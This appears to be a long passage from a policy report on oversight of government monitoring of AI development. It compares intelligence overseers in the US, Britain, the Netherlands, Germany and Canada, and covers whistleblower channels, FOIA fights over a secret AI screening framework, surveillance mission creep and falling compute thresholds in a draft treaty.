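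LeBlanc and Felten did better at first. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had disciplined the NSA over its telephone programme in 2009, ruled that Congress had meant the board to be independent and ordered the government to reinstate them. On 1 July an appeals panel suspended his order. It thought the government would probably win because the board's statute does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members. A later order from the D.C. Circuit (2025) shows that the panel included Gregory Katsas, who wrote the 2026 ruling against Anthropic. The court then put the appeal on hold to wait for *Slaughter*.

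In *Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, despite statutory limits on removal. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects members of dozens of other commissions to lose their protection too. But the Court's reasoning concerned bodies that make binding rules, decide cases or sue people. The privacy board does none of these things, so it might win the constitutional argument, but it could still lose because Congress never wrote any removal protection into its statute.

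The board's case was apparently still undecided in November 2026. On November 13, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the board. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered removals from two small government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). Even a complete victory would come too late for Felten, who could have stayed no later than January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum.

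The board's staff nevertheless published a report in April 2026. They praised the NSA's Section 702 surveillance programme and warned that the FBI might now be searching the data for information about Americans too rarely, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). An ACLU lawyer called the report the product of a single hostile member. The board replied that it was following rules it had adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. Following those rules doesn't make the report bipartisan, though, and the agencies can now cite it as support from their watchdog.

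The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to restrain agencies after *Slaughter*. Such a rule stops a regulator from acting when it has too few members, but it would also let a president disable a watchdog by firing its members. Congress could avoid this by making the government's monitoring power lapse whenever the watchdog lacks a quorum. A president who wanted the power would then have a reason to fill the seats. Congress could also give the work to its own audit body, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. Intelligence agencies have long resisted that office's audits, so a statute would need to spell out its access.

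### Britain's double lock

A British agency that wants to intercept someone's communications needs two approvals under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a system officials call the "double lock". A minister first decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. Then a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, reviews that decision. In an emergency the minister can act alone, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days and can cancel it.

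The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and has inspectors who visit the agencies to see how they use their powers. A panel of technical experts advises them. Each commissioner serves a renewable three-year term, and the prime minister generally cannot remove one early unless both houses of Parliament agree. But the prime minister decides what to leave out of the commissioner's published annual report.

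In February 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted material in part of its computer network where it could not be sure it was following the rules on access, copying and deletion. It had known about the risk for about three years. The commissioner, Adrian Fulford, concluded that MI5 had handled the material unlawfully and that judges had approved warrants on the basis of assurances MI5 had reason to doubt. He required much fuller explanations in new warrant applications and sent inspectors to check MI5's fixes. The public learned the details because Liberty, a civil rights group, was already suing the government.

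In January 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against the British intelligence agencies ruled that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 to April 2019 in how it stored data. It also faulted the Home Office for failing to ask questions when warning signs appeared. But it declined to cancel the warrants because doing so could harm national security.

Under the double lock, judges could therefore refuse a warrant, but they didn't have enough information to know when they should. MI5 itself disclosed the problem. An agency that wanted to retain training records obtained from an AI company could give similar assurances about who would see them and when it would delete them. To check those assurances, an overseer would have to test the computer system itself, ideally before the first warrant and at intervals afterwards.

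### Dutch, German and Canadian overseers

The Netherlands divides these tasks between two bodies. Since 2018 a three-member board, known by its Dutch initials TIB, has reviewed the most intrusive operations after a minister approves them and before they begin. At least two members must have long experience as judges, so the third can be a technical expert. If the board finds a request unlawful, the operation cannot go ahead. The other body, the CTIVD, investigates operations while they are under way or after they end. Its staff can look directly into the computer systems of the two intelligence services.

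The services complained that prior approval was too slow and rigid for tracking foreign hackers, who may switch servers within hours. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 therefore moved some of the checking from the approval board to the CTIVD, which can now order the services to stop an operation under that law. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the software developer who was the board's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan because he thought it would leave him little to check.

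A body that monitors AI development would face the same trade-off. A board can sensibly approve a satellite search or a data centre inspection in advance, but a search for a training job that moves between rented servers may need a supervisor who oversees the search as it happens.

Germany's system resulted from a lawsuit by Reporters Without Borders and several journalists against the BND, the foreign intelligence service. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the German state. It struck down the rules for the BND's foreign surveillance and required independent oversight by a court-like body and by inspectors with broad access to the service's work. Agencies often refuse to show overseers material from a foreign partner because the partner has not agreed to it. The Court held that this practice must not obstruct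 the new oversight, so the BND would have to arrange its partnerships accordingly.

Germany's Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. Six judges approve the main surveillance measures of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, in advance, while a separate administrative arm inspects how staff carry them out. A parliamentary panel elects the judges for a single 12-year term, so they have no reason to seek favor in the hope of reappointment. The council reports mostly to that panel, in secret, so the public learns little about what it finds.

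Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, founded in 2019, can review a subject across every federal department. An American inspector general normally covers a single agency, but the June 2026 order divides the screening of AI models among the NSA, the Treasury and others. The Canadian review agency has a right to almost any document except cabinet secrets, but it cannot block anything. It publishes its reports after removing classified passages. It has complained of delays in its dealings with Canada's signals intelligence agency, the NSA's counterpart, and of having to rely on that agency's staff to search for files. A separate Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves some of the intelligence agencies' activities beforehand.

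### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The European Court of Human Rights set minimum standards for this kind of oversight in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* in May 2021. Civil liberties groups and journalists had challenged Britain's bulk interception after the 2013 leaks about the NSA. The Court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but said they need safeguards from the beginning of an operation to the end. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and officials must assess at each stage whether it is still necessary and proportionate. The Court also examines whether national law clearly covers:

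1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which an individual's communications may be intercepted
3. the procedure for authorisation
4. how analysts select, examine and use the material
5. the precautions for sharing it with others
6. time limits on interception and storage, and rules for deletion
7. supervision by an independent authority with power to deal with breaches
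8. independent review afterwards, again with power to deal with breaches

Britain's former system failed because a minister alone authorised the warrants, applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts did not need separate internal approval to search for a particular person. The double lock had already replaced approval by a minister alone when the judgment was given.

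One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, objected that the majority had made mass surveillance normal in return for procedural safeguards. The phone-records case partly supports his objection, because the NSA's programme had many rules and still achieved little. A state could satisfy all eight points without showing that its collection works. The judgment also binds only members of the Council of Europe, not the United States or China, and it concerns communications, not chip registers or electricity bills. Its stages are still a useful template for an AI monitoring law, particularly the requirement to justify the search terms as well as the collection.

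### Who could judge a benchmark or a finding?

| Body | Access to systems | Technical staff | Can it stop an operation? | Protection from dismissal | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | Own agency; its department head can block some audits | Mainly auditors, some specialists | No | Weak: notice and reasons | Yes, minus secrets |
| US privacy board | Counterterrorism files | Few | No | None stated in its statute | Yes, but needs a quorum for board reports |
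| British commissioner | Broad legal right | Inspectors and an expert panel | Yes, by refusing warrants | Strong during a short term | Prime minister can cut passages |
| Dutch approval board (TIB) | The request and answers to questions | Room for one expert member | Yes, beforehand | Fixed term, limited grounds | Annual report |
| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | Direct | Yes | Yes, in some hacking cases | Fixed term, limited grounds | Yes, minus secrets |
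| German council | Broad, inside the BND | Yes, in its administrative arm | Yes, beforehand | Strong: single 12-year term | Little |
| Canadian review agency | Nearly all documents, with delays | Some | No | Removal only for cause | Yes, minus secrets |

The NSA's inspector general could already check whether officials apply the classified AI benchmark evenly. Auditors would need every model's score, the threshold on the day of each decision, and the director's reasons. They could then look for models with similar scores that were treated differently, or for a designation made before the test. This is ordinary audit work for people with the right clearances. But the president can remove an inspector general who finds favouritism, and the 2025 cases showed that a court might not reverse the removal even when it was illegal.

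Checking whether the benchmark measures dangerous hacking ability would take much more. The overseer would need the test problems, scoring software, records of past runs, access to the model and enough compute to repeat some tests, as well as people who have designed such tests. A permanent team of perhaps a dozen could do it, though a government office would have trouble matching AI companies' pay. The British panel and the Dutch approval board show how an overseer can bring in technical experts. CAISI's testers have the right skills, but they work for the executive branch and helped clear GPT-5.6, so they would sometimes be reviewing their own decisions.

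Reviewing a finding of illegal training is a different problem, because most of these bodies check whether an agency may collect information and rarely check whether its conclusions are right. The Dutch CTIVD has the best combination of access and technical staff for this, and the German council has the clearest right to see material from foreign partners. Either would still need engineers who can tell a training cluster from a cryptocurrency mine and read a data centre's activity logs. They would also need the raw images and intercepts, including any evidence against the finding.

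Such a review would have to be fast. The Justice Department's audit of 29 applications took nearly two years, whereas the draft MIRI treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself. A panel of judges and engineers could examine the evidence before officials impose a penalty, and hear from someone whose job is to argue that the site is innocent. Auditors could later sample cases, including those the agency had dismissed, and check each conclusion against the files. If a government had to act first, the panel could still review the case within days, as British commissioners do with urgent warrants. A later review would do little for anyone whose data centre had already been bombed, so a government should not be able to use the emergency route for irreversible measures unless waiting would plainly be more dangerous.

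## Leaks, whistleblowers and public records

Congress, judges and inspectors have often started examining a secret programme only after somebody leaked it. American law also gives intelligence employees an authorised way to report wrongdoing, and lets anyone request government records. But the executive branch controls much of both processes, and in 2026 it refused to release its rules for screening AI models.

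### Disclosures that started investigations

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole more than 1,000 documents. They mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress. Both members returned their copies to the FBI, but the Washington Post published a story over the attorney general's objections. One memo encouraged agents to interview more dissenters because the interviews would "enhance the paranoia" in their circles.

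Another of the stolen papers, a routing slip, carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked the FBI what it meant. When officials would not tell him, he sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets anyone request federal records. In December 1973 he obtained the first documents, which he would not have known to ask for without the burglary.

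Formal notice to Congress about possibly illegal CIA activities achieved less than press coverage did. In 1973 the CIA compiled nearly 700 pages on its own activities of this kind, and its director briefed the senior legislators responsible for overseeing the agency. They did not investigate. The Senate set up the Church Committee only after Seymour Hersh reported some of the same activities in the New York Times in December 1974.

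### The Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, copied a huge number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. On 5 June the Guardian published a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over customers' call records daily. Later stories described how the NSA collected messages from American internet companies and how Britain intercepted communications in bulk.

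The call-records order had the clearest effect. It let the ACLU sue over the Section 215 telephone programme, which Congress ended by law in 2015. The same law required the government to publish yearly counts of surveillance orders and targets, and the secret court's significant opinions, at least in summary. President Obama had already limited the purposes for which agencies could use communications collected in bulk. Britain rewrote its interception law in 2016. But Congress kept the programme that collects communications from internet companies, renewing it in 2018 and 2024.

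The government argues that Snowden did far more damage than any of this required. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee unanimously concluded that he had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes unrelated to anyone's privacy. Officials said terrorists had changed how they communicated, and James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said the disclosures had sped up the spread of strong encryption by about seven years. Snowden has lived in Russia since prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, which allows no public-interest defence.

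Outsiders can't check most of the claimed harm, because the damage assessments are secret. But the committee was right that Snowden disclosed more than was needed to expose the telephone programme. One court order was enough for that, yet he also gave a Hong Kong newspaper details of NSA hacking in Hong Kong and mainland China. Leaks about AI monitoring could also either expose abuse or reveal more than that requires. A leaked memo showing that the NSA kept users' conversations after testing a model could expose an abuse, whereas one stating the size of the smallest data centre a satellite can detect would mostly help people hide data centres from monitors.

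The House committee also faulted Snowden for not using lawful channels. He says he raised his concerns with colleagues; the NSA found one relevant email, in which he asked a legal question. A complaint might have failed anyway. Judges had approved the telephone programme and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an inspector general could have found no violation. As a contractor, Snowden also had little legal protection against reprisal at the time.

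### The lawful route for intelligence employees

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how an employee or contractor can take a classified complaint to Congress. An NSA analyst could use this process, for example, after learning that the agency had unlawfully retained users' conversations with a model it tested.

1. The analyst reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The term covers serious abuses and violations of law in an intelligence activity, false statements to Congress, and reprisals, but not disagreements about policy.
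2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the analyst may approach the committees directly, but must first obtain and follow official instructions on how to do so securely.

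The analyst cannot ask a court to overrule any of these decisions.

In August 2019 this process failed at the third step. An intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent, and on 26 August sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead of forwarding it to Congress within seven days. The department's lawyers concluded that the deadline did not apply because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority.

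Congress learned of the complaint because Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that he had one he could not show them. The administration gave Congress the complaint on 25 September, after a subpoena and several newspaper stories. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson two months after the acquittal.

In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, which removes the ground the Justice Department used. But the president can still dismiss the inspector general, and the intelligence director still influences the fourth step. A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, reached congressional leaders in February 2026, about eight months after an employee filed it. The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of stalling over the security instructions, which the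 office denied.

Intelligence agency employees have weaker remedies for reprisal than other federal workers, who can usually appeal to an independent board and then to a court. In the intelligence agencies, an inspector general investigates, and a panel of three inspectors general can review the result. But the inspectors general can only recommend a remedy, and the head of the agency accused of the reprisal decides whether to provide one. An agency can also end an employee's career by revoking their security clearance, and courts have mostly declined to review such decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988.

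CAISI's model testers work outside the intelligence agencies, so the stronger civil service rules apply to them. But to report misuse of the NSA's classified results, they would still have to find a recipient authorised to see those results.

### Company staff and treaty whistleblowers

Staff at AI companies face a different obstacle. Companies allegedly use restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which deter employees from reporting problems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would protect staff who report AI security weaknesses or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's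 *S. 1792*. Legisletter showed no action on the bill between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

California, where several of the largest developers are based, protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Its 2025 law on frontier AI adds protection for some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if the conduct is legal. An engineer who told the state that an employer was illegally giving users' conversations to the NSA might have some protection. An NSA analyst who reported the same conduct would have to rely on the 1998 act.

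The treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would protect employees, suppliers, researchers and public officials who report treaty violations or other serious extinction risks in good faith. Governments would have to prevent retaliation and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and nondisclosure agreements could not block protected reports. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty.

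The treaty would clearly protect an intelligence officer who revealed that their own government was hiding a data centre. Protection is much less clear for an officer who revealed that colleagues were using treaty data to follow a journalist, because the protected subjects do not include abuse by the monitors, except for exposing a whistleblower's identity, which is a treaty violation. Reports must also go to the treaty's agency or a member government, and the text does not mention legislatures, courts or the press. The treaty could fix both problems by protecting reports of misused monitoring powers and letting security-cleared legislators and inspectors receive them.

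### The request for the AI framework

At a White House meeting in August 2026, the administration showed its unpublished framework for screening AI models to companies that had already commented on a draft. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, Axios reports, so they had to work largely from memory. Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. The sources told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

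On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under FOIA from the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. It did not ask the NSA, which can withhold almost anything about its activities under a 1959 law. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, and its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the information could become outdated within weeks because companies keep releasing new models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that a week later more than two dozen organisations from left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

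*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a government clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

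On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details from the government's index:

| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
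|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told reporters on 3 August, that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the official was mistaken or somebody classified the document later, which the rules allow under strict conditions. Exemption 5 also looks weak, because it mainly protects advice given before a decision, and the framework was a finished policy that officials had already shown to companies. For Exemption 3, the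 government cites a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. That law's secrecy rule protects what companies tell the government, so it is hard to apply to rules the government wrote itself.

The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from AI companies' confidential customer lists. That would not justify withholding the criteria for choosing the partners. The only record the government identified on legal authority was the draft order, which predates the signed one by nine days. The Justice Department may have fuller legal advice, but Protect Democracy did not sue it.

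Despite this refusal, the index shows that officials were still, in mid-September, naming companies cleared for early access, well after the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The index is better evidence that approvals continued than an account from unnamed sources, though it doesn't show that officials blocked any release.

By early December no court appeared to have ruled on the exemptions. Judges require the government to explain the harm from disclosure, but they often accept the explanation. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a Washington judge let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to restrict foreign companies in April 2026, because releasing them could expose intelligence capabilities and targets. The government won only after filing further arguments. A judge could read the seven-page framework in private and order officials to release any parts that are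 not secret.

### The halt to published evaluations

The public has also lost information that CAISI used to volunteer. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which rests on unnamed sources. Officials reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing inside the government was expected to continue.

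CAISI still published some work during the pause. On 23 July, it and its British counterpart released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The assessment informed readers about the model's danger without explaining how to carry out the attack.

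In August Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported block on assessments, and complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). By November the centre's staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But on 24 November it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about testing methods. So the government still publishes some work on how to test models but much less about what its tests find, which makes it hard to tell whether officials treat competing American developers alike.

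### What can be public

In its complaint, Protect Democracy expressly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold. It asks only for the rules, the participants and the reasons for granting access, which is a sensible limit.

| Information | Could the public see it? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems and answers | No | Developers could train models on them |
| Intelligence sources and detection limits | No | Cheats could avoid them |
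| Software flaws found in tests | After repair | Attackers could use them first |
| Exact threshold for a dangerous model | Perhaps | A developer could aim just below it |
| Legal basis | Yes | It reveals nothing about a model's abilities |
| Criteria for designating models and choosing partners | Yes | Companies need to know them, and judges need a standard |
| Numbers of models tested, designated and delayed | Yes, after a few months | With so few developers, prompt figures could identify one |
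| Rate of mistaken findings | Yes | Voters can judge whether the monitoring works |

The threshold is the hardest case for disclosure. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American benchmark with the European Union's public criteria, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. But a compute limit is easier to publish than a hacking test, because knowing the limit does not help developers hide what a model can do. The government could publish the kinds of ability the hacking test measures and give the exact score to developers and security-cleared overseers.

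The yearly surveillance counts that Congress required after Snowden's leaks are a useful precedent for reporting decisions. An AI report could give the number of models tested, the average delay, and how often a second team of testers disagreed with the first. Under a treaty, it could also give the number of suspected sites that turned out to be innocent. Officials cannot count the hidden sites they miss, but they could estimate the number by testing their methods on decoys. Publishing that estimate might show cheats how well they could hide, so the estimate should go to overseers with security clearances instead.

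## How monitoring spreads beyond its purpose

Published counts help outsiders notice when a surveillance programme grows. Past programmes have grown in four ways: officials searched old data for new reasons, applied a power to new kinds of people, loosened their own rules for using it, or lowered the threshold at which it applied. Thresholds for limits on AI development would be especially likely to fall, because developers need less compute each year to build a model of the same ability.

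### New uses of old data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a yearly process in which the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The secret surveillance court reviewed the rules, and the government then directed companies to help. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026).

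Every target had to be a foreigner abroad, but the agencies also received messages that Americans sent to targets. The FBI received data on about 3% of targets in 2025. Its staff could search the data it received for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

FBI staff used the data improperly 278,000 times, according to a court opinion released in May 2023 (McBrien, 2023). They looked up crime victims, people arrested at the 2020 protests over George Floyd's killing, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a losing congressional candidate. Judge Rudolph Contreras called the violations "persistent and widespread" and warned that he might limit the FBI's access (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

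The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) attributes many of the violations to confusion. Some staff misunderstood the rule that a search must be likely to find foreign intelligence. A batch tool let them search many names at once, so one mistake could produce many improper searches. The FBI's software also included Section 702 data in searches by default. An agency with a register of chip owners could similarly end up using it beyond its purpose if every routine search covered all the agency's data.

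| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The Record's figure is for 2021, when the count was unusually high because about 1.9 million of the searches looked for possible victims of foreign hackers. The biggest drop came in 2022, after the FBI changed its software and required approval for large batches and sensitive searches. When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned most searches aimed only at finding evidence of a crime.

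The inspector general found in October 2025 that the widespread misuse seemed to have stopped and that most remaining violations were slips such as typing errors. But the review covered only one year under the new law, which the inspector general considered too short to show that the improvement would last. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head had resigned that April.

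The counts may also be too low. FBI staff could use a filter to find people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages, and the FBI did not log this as a search. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told CyberScoop that using the filter this way was clearly a search under the law (*The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026). Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, replied that most of these searches would probably have complied with the rules anyway, though he accepted that nobody has the data. The surveillance court reportedly sided with the critics in March 2026, and the administration planned to appeal. The opinion is still secret, and the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it on 24 November.

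The filter probably does not explain most of the fall, because the biggest drop followed changes to a different tool. But the uncounted searches show that an agency can meet a limit partly by choosing what to count. An AI law would need to define a search broadly enough to include filters, automated alerts and questions analysts put to an AI system.

### New targets

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, from the intelligence agencies to local councils. Ministers had promoted it mainly as a law against terrorism and serious crime, but it let councils follow people covertly to prevent or detect any crime, however minor, or to prevent disorder.

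In early 2008 officials from Poole Borough Council in southern England watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school, which they did. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance had been improper and unnecessary. Other councils used the same law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, against dog fouling, littering and illegal dumping. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 operations by 372 councils in two years.

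Councils replied, fairly, that the act restrained them, because they could previously watch people without formal authorisation. But the requirement did not stop Poole, because the council's own staff approved the surveillance. Parliament changed the rules in 2012. Councils now need a magistrate's approval and can generally use covert surveillance only for offences that carry at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Their use of the power was already falling before the change, and it fell further afterwards.

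Congress widened Section 702 in 2024 by adding the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the surveillance court refused the government's first application on this basis, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not state the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April. Under the same 2024 law, almost any service provider with access to communications equipment can now be required to help the government. CyberScoop reports that data centres were the undisclosed reason for this change. The Biden administration promised to use it only for that purpose, but the Trump administration has made no such promise.

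### Looser internal rules

After the Senate exposed COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign against domestic political groups, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 for domestic security investigations. To open a full investigation, agents needed specific facts suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in violence that broke federal law. The number of domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to 626 by September 1976. Most of the drop came before the guidelines took effect, while Congress and the press were examining the FBI.

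Levi's successors kept the guidelines but gradually asked for less evidence.

| Year | Attorney general | What changed for FBI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Edward Levi | Needed specific facts pointing to political violence for a full investigation |
| 1983 | William French Smith | Needed only a "reasonable indication", and could act on statements advocating crime |
| 2002 | John Ashcroft | Could visit public events and search the internet for terrorism without a lead |
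| 2008 | Michael Mukasey | Could open an "assessment" without any factual basis, and use informants and physical surveillance in it |

Attorney General Smith changed the FBI's rules because he thought they made agents too timid, and Attorney General Ashcroft changed them again after the September 11 attacks. Neither needed a vote in Congress, which had considered a statutory charter for the FBI in 1979 but never passed one. In the two years to March 2011, the FBI opened more than 82,000 assessments of people and groups. Agents found enough to justify a fuller investigation in only about 3,300 of them.

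The president could loosen the rules for screening AI models as easily as an attorney general can loosen the FBI's guidelines. Outsiders could at least compare the FBI's guidelines from one attorney general to the next, but they might not notice a change in the screening rules.

### Lower thresholds

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972, when $10,000 was worth about $73,000 in 2023 dollars. Inflation has since brought many more ordinary customers into the system without any official deciding to watch them, and banks now file about 20 million reports a year. In March 2025 the Treasury also deliberately lowered the threshold to $200 for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postal areas near the Mexican border. After lawsuits, it raised the figure to $1,000 that September.

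Unlike a fixed cash threshold, which inflation makes stricter, a fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as technology improves. Officials therefore have a legitimate reason to lower it repeatedly to keep it effective. The number of people monitored then grows while the purpose stays the same, so this is not mission creep in the usual sense.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4×10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. The parties could change the thresholds later, and the draft deliberately requires only a small number of governments to agree to a change.

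Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

1. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5×10^21 operations.
2. A run of 10^24 therefore takes about 290 chips.
3. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7×10^22.
4. That takes about 11 chips for 100 days.

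At the prices Scher and colleagues give, 290 chips cost about $9 million and 11 cost about $340,000. Today the owner of the 290 chips would usually be a company or a major laboratory, and a monitor could look for the purchase or the power supply. Three years later, the owner of the 11 chips could be a university department, a small start-up or a wealthy hobbyist. Eleven chips use roughly as much power as a few electric ovens, and they fall below the draft's 16-chip limit, so the owner could lawfully keep them somewhere inspectors don't visit. Even now, 16 chips could pass the 10^22 threshold in about 18 days, so the approval rule already relies on the owner's honesty for a cluster of that size.

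The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| Assumed rate | Chips needed after three years | Time until 16 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 49 | 4.9 years |
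| Falls threefold a year | 11 | 2.6 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 2 | 1.7 years |

A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that progress has been much slower for small models, because the most valuable inventions mainly help large ones. If so, the small clusters in this example might stay harmless for longer. But one invention can bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. Neither study establishes how fast models have improved since 2023, so a treaty should not be based on the threefold rate. Yet even at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, the run falls under the 16-chip limit within five years, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades.

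### The research ban

Scher and colleagues warn that if progress continues, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore propose banning research that makes AI training more efficient, so that the thresholds would not have to keep falling.

The ban would protect the owners of small computers by having researchers monitored instead. The draft covers certain machine learning research at first, but Scher and colleagues expect that the ban may have to expand to other approaches to AI if those look likely to lead to superintelligence.

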